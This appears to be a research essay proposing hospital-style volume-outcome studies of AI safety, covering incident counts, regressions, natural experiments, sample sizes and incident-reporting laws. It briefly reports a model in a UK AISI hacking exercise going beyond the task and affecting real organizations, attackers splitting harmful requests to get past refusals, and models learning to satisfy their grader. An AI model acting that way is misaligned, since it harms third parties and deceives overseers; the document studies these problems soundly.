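The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing the problem. In Anthropic's own review, by comparison, only six of 141,006 runs led to the incidents it found in July. The tasks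 and models differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a few runs can reveal more than a very large number if their conditions are better suited to exposing the problem.

Published reports probably also understate how often failures recur. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared. SiliconANGLE reports that the company handled the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident and made it public the next day. If developers leave out failures that resemble earlier ones, each kind of failure will appear to happen only once, and the public will wrongly conclude that developers have learned to prevent it.

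OpenAI's new policy should reduce that problem, but it also changes the count. The company published six reports when it introduced the policy on September 16, and the total had reached 19 a month later, according to Forlini's article. A chart by publication date would show incidents tripling in a month, even though most of them happened in the spring.

Legal reporting duties could make the incident record more consistent. Fortune (2026) notes that no American law requires such disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. These deadlines would help shorten delays like the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email. They would do less about the 54 days before that, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach and so couldn't report it.

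### Attackers learn too

Unlike surgery, AI deployment involves people who deliberately try to make the system cause harm and who can study how it responds to them. Kasneci and Kasneci describe attackers who treat a refusal as a hint and spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

Wide release helps attackers in the same way it helps the developer, by giving rare weaknesses more chances to appear. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 attempts. Ten attackers who each try 100 times a day would have a 63% chance of getting past it within 100 days. A thousand attackers trying at the same rate would have that chance within one day, and whoever succeeded could tell the others how. The attacker also knows at once that an attempt has worked, while the developer has to detect it among other traffic. More use makes the system safer against attack only if the developer finds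 and repairs weaknesses faster than attackers find and share them.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise suggests that attackers are learning to use AI systems, but it is not evidence that they are getting better at defeating the systems' safeguards. Like other incident counts, it can't distinguish an increase in the number of attackers from an increase in the harm each one does.

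Some of these attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't withdraw the copies and usually can't see what people do with them, so attackers can practice on it as much as they like without the developer learning anything from it.

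## How a hospital-style study of AI would work

Most of the medical methods would work for AI, but the simplest one, comparing institutions, would not. Researchers compared hundreds of hospitals to learn that busy ones usually do better, whereas only a handful of companies run the leading AI models. Unlike a hospital, a developer can give exactly the same case to two versions of its system and decide at random how much experience each version learns from. A good study would rely on these experiments and use comparisons between companies only as a check.

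### What to count

| In the surgical studies | In a study of AI |
|---|---|
| Hospital or surgeon | Developer, product or region |
| Operation | Conversation, task or mile |
| Death | Harm, graded by severity |
| How ill the patients are | Request mix: what people ask for and how risky it is |
| Operations a year | Conversations in recent months, and how many of them the developer examined |
| Closure of a nearby clinic | An event that changes use for reasons unrelated to safety |

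The hardest choice is which unit to treat as a hospital. Comparing hospitals works because each one learns mostly from its own patients. If a company runs the same chatbot in France and Japan, a repair prompted by French users can reach Japanese users the same day, so both countries benefit from all the company's experience. Comparing the two countries would show no effect of volume even if the company had learned a lot. A region is a good unit only for failures specific to it, such as threats in local slang that the company's filters miss.

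A patient's death is a clear outcome, but people can disagree about whether an AI's answer was harmful, so graders need a written scale. The lowest grade might cover answers that waste someone's time, a higher grade might cover answers that could injure a person who followed them, and the highest might cover answers that could help someone kill many people. Researchers should count each grade separately. If they combine the grades into one score, the choice of weights can determine which model appears safer. GPT-5.4, for example, gave less help with crime than GPT-5 but produced more hateful content.

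An agent's harm per task will tend to rise as people give it longer tasks, so a study of agents should also report harm per hour of work.

### Giving every version the same requests

Medical researchers can't repeat an operation on the same patient under the same conditions, so they use medical records to adjust for differences between patients. An AI developer can avoid most of this problem by replaying the same requests through successive models, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. Suppose a chatbot gets everyday requests and riskier medical ones. The medical share grows from 10% in January to 30% in June, and the company replaces the model in between. The table gives harms per 100,000 conversations.

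| Version | Everyday requests | Medical requests | January's mix | June's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 50 | 6.8 | 16.4 |
| New | 1 | 30 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

The company would measure a rate of 6.8 in January and 9.7 in June, an increase of 43%, although the new version is safer for both kinds of request. If the company replays January's conversations through the new version, the rate falls by 43%. With June's conversations, the new version's rate is 41% lower than the old one's.

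The mix of requests has large effects on how often behaviors occur. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release and from the previous one, with everything else in the simulation unchanged. The rate of the most affected behavior differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets. Researchers looking for a 20% improvement could easily mistake a difference that large for learning, or miss real learning because of it.

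Replaying is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They then had a language model judge which continuation of a task was real and which was simulated. At first, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access.

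The replayed conversations also need to stay out of the developer's training data. Training on them would lower the harm rate on those conversations without necessarily lowering it elsewhere. An outside auditor could keep the set secret and replace part of it each year. To link the results, the auditor would run both the old and new sets through the same model. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods behind an inflation index.

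### A regression for harm and volume

With monthly figures from several products, a researcher could compare each product with itself over time, as the fixed-effects studies did with hospitals:

log(harm rate of product *p* in month *t*) = αₚ + λₜ + β × log(volume of *p* in the three months before *t*) + μᵥ + δ × log(safety spending on *p* in those months) + θ × request mix + error

- **αₚ** is a constant for each product, which covers lasting differences such as a cautious design or unusually careful customers.
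- **λₜ** covers whatever changed for every product in month *t*, such as a safety technique that all the developers adopted.
- **β** is the effect of volume. If β is −0.32, doubling the volume lowers the harm rate by about 20%.
- **μᵥ** is a constant for each model version *v*.
- **δ** is the effect of spending on safety staff, tests and computing.
- **θ** is the effect of the share of requests that are risky. The researcher can drop this term if all the harm rates come from the same replayed conversations.

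The study would compare this month's harm rate with deployment volume from earlier months, because a developer needs time to find and fix a failure. The delay also means that this month's harm rate can't have caused the volume, although a product that has been getting safer for a year may have been attracting users all that time.

The term for the model version, μᵥ, makes β hard to interpret. Suppose a company learns from 100 million conversations and puts all the lessons into its next model. The μᵥ term will absorb the whole improvement, and β will be close to zero even though users made the improvement possible. If the researcher leaves μᵥ out, β will include every unrelated improvement that arrived with the new model. It is best to report both results. With μᵥ, the regression measures learning while the model stays the same, mainly through changes to filters and instructions.

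More users bring in more money, which can pay for more safety work. If the regression omits safety spending, β includes this benefit of scale as well as learning. Adding spending to the regression brings β closer to measuring learning alone.

There are also too few developers. Five companies observed for 36 months provide 180 monthly observations, but a company's results in one month resemble its results in the next. If the correlation between any two of a company's months is 0.5, the 180 are equivalent to about ten independent observations, by the formula used earlier for patients who share a hospital, and that is too few to estimate this many effects.

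A researcher with access to one company's records could do better by comparing languages. The monthly term would then absorb improvements to the model as a whole, and β would show whether harm fell faster in languages whose use grew faster. This comparison would detect only lessons specific to a language. The company might spend more on languages with more paying customers, so the researcher would still need to know how much it spent on each one.

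### Events that change volume

A regression can't rule out that something else changed both volume and safety. Ideally, the study would use an event that changed only volume, as the closures of Swedish cancer clinics nearly did.

Outages change volume suddenly, but they are usually too short to have a detectable effect on the harm rate. Losing one day of use in a quarter cuts that quarter's volume by about 1%. If a doubling of volume lowers the harm rate by 20%, that loss would raise the rate by less than 0.4%. Starting from 10 harms per 100,000 conversations, a researcher would need to grade about 12 billion conversations in each group to detect the difference. A faulty update could also cause both the outage and new harms. A long outage at a competitor would be more useful because it could send extra users to a company that had changed nothing, though those users might make different requests.

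A national ban can last long enough to matter, but the reason for it will often be connected to safety. If a government bans a chatbot over safety or privacy, the company will probably change the product to get the ban lifted, and those changes could explain any later difference in harm. A ban caused by a trade dispute would be better. Even then, if the company uses the same model in other countries, the model would keep learning from users there, so the researcher should look at failures specific to the banned country's language.

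Staggered regional launches add volume in steps, which gives several chances to measure its effect. But developers may launch when they think a product is safe enough, or where they expect few difficulties, so the launch order would have to depend on something unrelated to safety, such as a lottery or the opening dates of data centers. New regions also bring new kinds of requests, so the researcher should measure harm on conversations from the existing regions. The Swedish researchers similarly left out patients from the closed clinics' areas.

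Usage caps look more promising. If a company limits free users to 20 messages a day because it is short of computing power, volume can fall sharply for a reason unrelated to safety. But the same shortage may leave less computing power for safety tests. Caps also mostly affect heavy users, whose requests may be unusual, so the researcher would again need a fixed set of conversations. Giving different users different caps wouldn't help, because they would all still get the same model.

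Changes in data-use consent are the best of these candidates, because they change how much a company can learn without necessarily changing how much people use its product. Suppose a court orders a company to ask permission before it examines conversations, and the share it may examine falls from 80% to 30%. People use the chatbot and pay for it as much as before, but the company can learn from 62.5% fewer conversations. Researchers could then separate the effect of learning from the effect of scale, which they can't do with a hospital closure.

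The change in how much data a company has must come from outside the company, since a company might ask for more data because it has a safety problem. Comparing users who consent with users who don't would be pointless, because both groups talk to the same model. Williams and colleagues warned that new privacy rules could change which conversations are available for replay, so a researcher should measure harm on conversations collected before the change. The result would cover only the kinds of learning that the new rule restricts. For example, if the company could still scan every conversation for crime, the study would not measure the effect of what it learned from those scans.

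### A direct experiment

A developer doesn't need to wait for a court or a trade dispute. It could give its safety teams random samples of real conversations that differ only in size:

1. Take a large set of recent conversations and put some aside for the final test.
2. Assign each team at random to receive either 100,000 or 10 million of the rest.
3. Give every team the same starting model, the same deadline and the same number of people, computers and dollars.
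4. Let each team repair the model and its filters without seeing the others' work.
5. Replay the conversations set aside through all the repaired versions, and have graders who don't know which team made which version compare the harm rates.

If 10 in every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful answer, the smaller sample contains about 10 such answers and the larger one about 1,000. Teams with the larger sample can therefore study about 100 times as many failures, while both groups have the same money and skill on average. This comparison isolates what teams learn from volume more directly than any other considered here.

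Adding teams with more reviewers would show whether learning is limited by the number of conversations or by the number of people reviewing them. If a larger sample helps only those teams, the company already has more failures than it can investigate. Another group could work with WildChat, a free public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of private ones. If that group did equally well, a company with no users could learn as much as one with millions.

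The experiment would do users little harm, because the developer needn't release any of the test versions and can combine all the teams' repairs at the end. But replayed conversations stay the same whatever the new model does, so the experiment would miss attackers who change their methods after a repair. In a follow-up, the developer could release the versions to randomly chosen groups of users, if each version had passed the usual safety tests.

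### How many conversations to grade

The number of conversations depends on how rare the harm is and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates, then for rare harms

conversations per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 10 harms per 100,000 to 8, this becomes

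7.84 × 0.00018 ÷ 0.00002² ≈ 3.5 million

The researcher would then expect about 350 harms in one group and 280 in the other. The largest sample Williams and colleagues used had about 700,000 conversations, a fifth of what each group would need.

| Harms per 100,000 with the smaller sample | With the larger sample | Graded conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.5 million |
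| 10 | 5 | 470,000 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 35 million |

If every doubling of experience lowered the rate by 20%, a hundredfold difference in experience would lower it from 10 to 2.3. An experiment with very different sample sizes could therefore detect rapid learning with far fewer than the millions of conversations needed to detect slow learning.

Grader errors increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose the grader misses one harmful answer in five and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones in every 100,000. The measured rates would then be 13 and 11.4 per 100,000 instead of 10 and 8, and each group would need about 7.5 million conversations. Using the same conversations in both groups reduces the number needed, because some requests produce a harmful answer from both versions and so add no noise to the comparison. If half of the 8 harms per 100,000 occur on requests where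 the other version also fails, about 2 million conversations would be enough.

Differences between teams could be a bigger obstacle. Two teams with identical samples will make different repairs, so with one team per group, the result might show only that one team was better. Grading more conversations can't make up for having only one or two teams in each group. If the harm rates of equally experienced teams had a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000, the researcher would need about eight teams and 7 million graded conversations for each sample size.

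Grading 7 million conversations at a minute each would take a person about 58 years of full-time work, so a language model would have to do most of the grading. People can check every answer it flags, but only a sample of those it passes. By the rule of three, even if they found no missed harms among 30,000 passed answers, the rate of missed harms could still be as high as 10 per 100,000, the same rate the study is trying to measure. A better check is to mix known harmful answers into the sample and see how many the grader catches.

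### Where AI differs from surgery

Lessons spread much faster in AI than among hospitals, because a developer can copy a repair to every running instance of a model at once. If the repair works, this difference helps learning more than any other. In the French ovarian cancer study, Huguet and colleagues estimated that sharing busy hospitals' decisions would achieve about half the benefit of moving all the patients there. They also found that quieter hospitals gave chemotherapy first less often, even though those hospitals had more to gain from it. Small AI developers might likewise gain most if larger companies shared their lessons. But when lessons spread faster, it is harder to find a comparison group that hasn't received them.

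The small number of AI developers is mainly a problem for the study, but it may also slow learning. Heart surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures than from their own, and an AI company has few other companies to learn from.

Developers replace models within months, whereas a surgeon may work for 30 years. Each replacement gives the developer a chance to build in what it has learned, but may introduce new faults or undo earlier fixes. Frequent replacement also leaves researchers little time to measure any one version.

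Grading by other models lets a developer learn from far more conversations than people could read. But if a company uses the same grader to train and test a model, the model may learn to satisfy the grader, and the measured harm rate will fall faster than the real one. The study should use a separate grader, ideally one that an outsider runs. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but this may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their grader in the WildChat test, the average error of their forecasts for dishonest and similar behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant.

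Finally, a hospital usually knows whether its patient died, but a chatbot developer rarely knows what somebody did after reading an answer. This makes it harder to measure harm and to learn from it. A grader can judge only whether an answer looks dangerous. Researchers could follow up with volunteers, but serious harms are rare. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies that a panel of 10,000 weekly users would include only about 15 people who showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

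### What developers would have to publish

Existing reporting rules provide little of the data that such a study needs. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful AI models. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

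California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Apart from deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), it covers two things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
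- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach and the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not have qualified, nor would most of the harmful answers that a study of chatbots would count.

A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include how much the model was used, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Members of the public can submit reports confidentially too, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for the state's reporting portal. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary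 of combined, anonymized details, so even if companies published their usage, a researcher couldn't match the incidents to the companies.

New York will require the same four items starting January 1, 2027, but within 72 hours. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) also exempts these reports from disclosure and makes the first yearly summary due in 2028. Chip Dispatch reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

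*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still has to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Congress could also change the rules through a draft bill that would override state AI laws, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a bill about reporting models' dangerous capabilities, but a model's capabilities don't show how often it does harm.

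The EU asks for more detail. It requires serious incidents to be documented and reported, with possible corrective measures, to its AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which is optional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the code, a report must include the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrections (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These details would help a researcher measure how quickly companies find and repair failures, but they don't include the amount of use either.

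The table compares what the study needs with these reporting duties.

| Data | Purpose | Do the rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly conversations or tasks, by product, version and language | Volume and exposure | No |
| Number of conversations examined by software and by people | Separating use from learning | No |
| Harms in a random graded sample, by severity, with the grader's error rates | Harm rate | No |
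| Results on a fixed set of replayed conversations | Removing changes in request mix | No |
| Dates of new models, filters and instructions | Model version | California requires release dates for new models |
| Safety staff and spending | Separating learning from scale | No |
| Dates when each failure happened, came to light and ended | Speed of repair | In part: the EU requires a timeline, the two states the incident's date |

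None of this would require a company to publish anyone's conversations. If companies object that competitors could use their volume and spending figures, an auditor could hold the figures and publish only the results. A legal duty to publish both harm and exposure also has precedent. Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate for driverless cars because California collects test mileage, but robotaxi companies that don't publish their driverless miles still can't be compared.

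### Which results would settle it

The researcher should decide what each result would mean before seeing the data. For the direct experiment, the main possibilities are:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Harm keeps falling as samples grow, with the same staff and budget | More use can make the system safer |
| Harm falls up to a certain sample size and then levels off | Use helps small developers, but larger ones gain little from growth |
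| Larger samples help only teams with more reviewers | The number of people investigating is the limit, not the number of users |
| Harm is the same for all sample sizes | The claim is wrong over the range tested |
| Harm rises with sample size | The teams are learning the wrong lessons, as when developers train on approval |

Finding no significant difference would not refute the claim. If both groups had a rate of 10 per 100,000, a study with 3.5 million conversations in each could have missed a difference of about 15% in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 5% would take about 31 million conversations per group. A developer that calls volume important should therefore state in advance the smallest improvement it expects from, say, ten times as many conversations, so that researchers can choose a sample large enough to refute the claim if it is false.

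Registering the plan publicly also makes later corrections visible, because anyone can compare the corrected analysis with the original plan. After seeing their results, Williams and colleagues found and reported two mistakes in the figures they had registered, both of which had favored their own method. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They had also miscalculated the forecasts from OpenAI's older tests, and correcting those forecasts weakened the evidence that their method was better, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.
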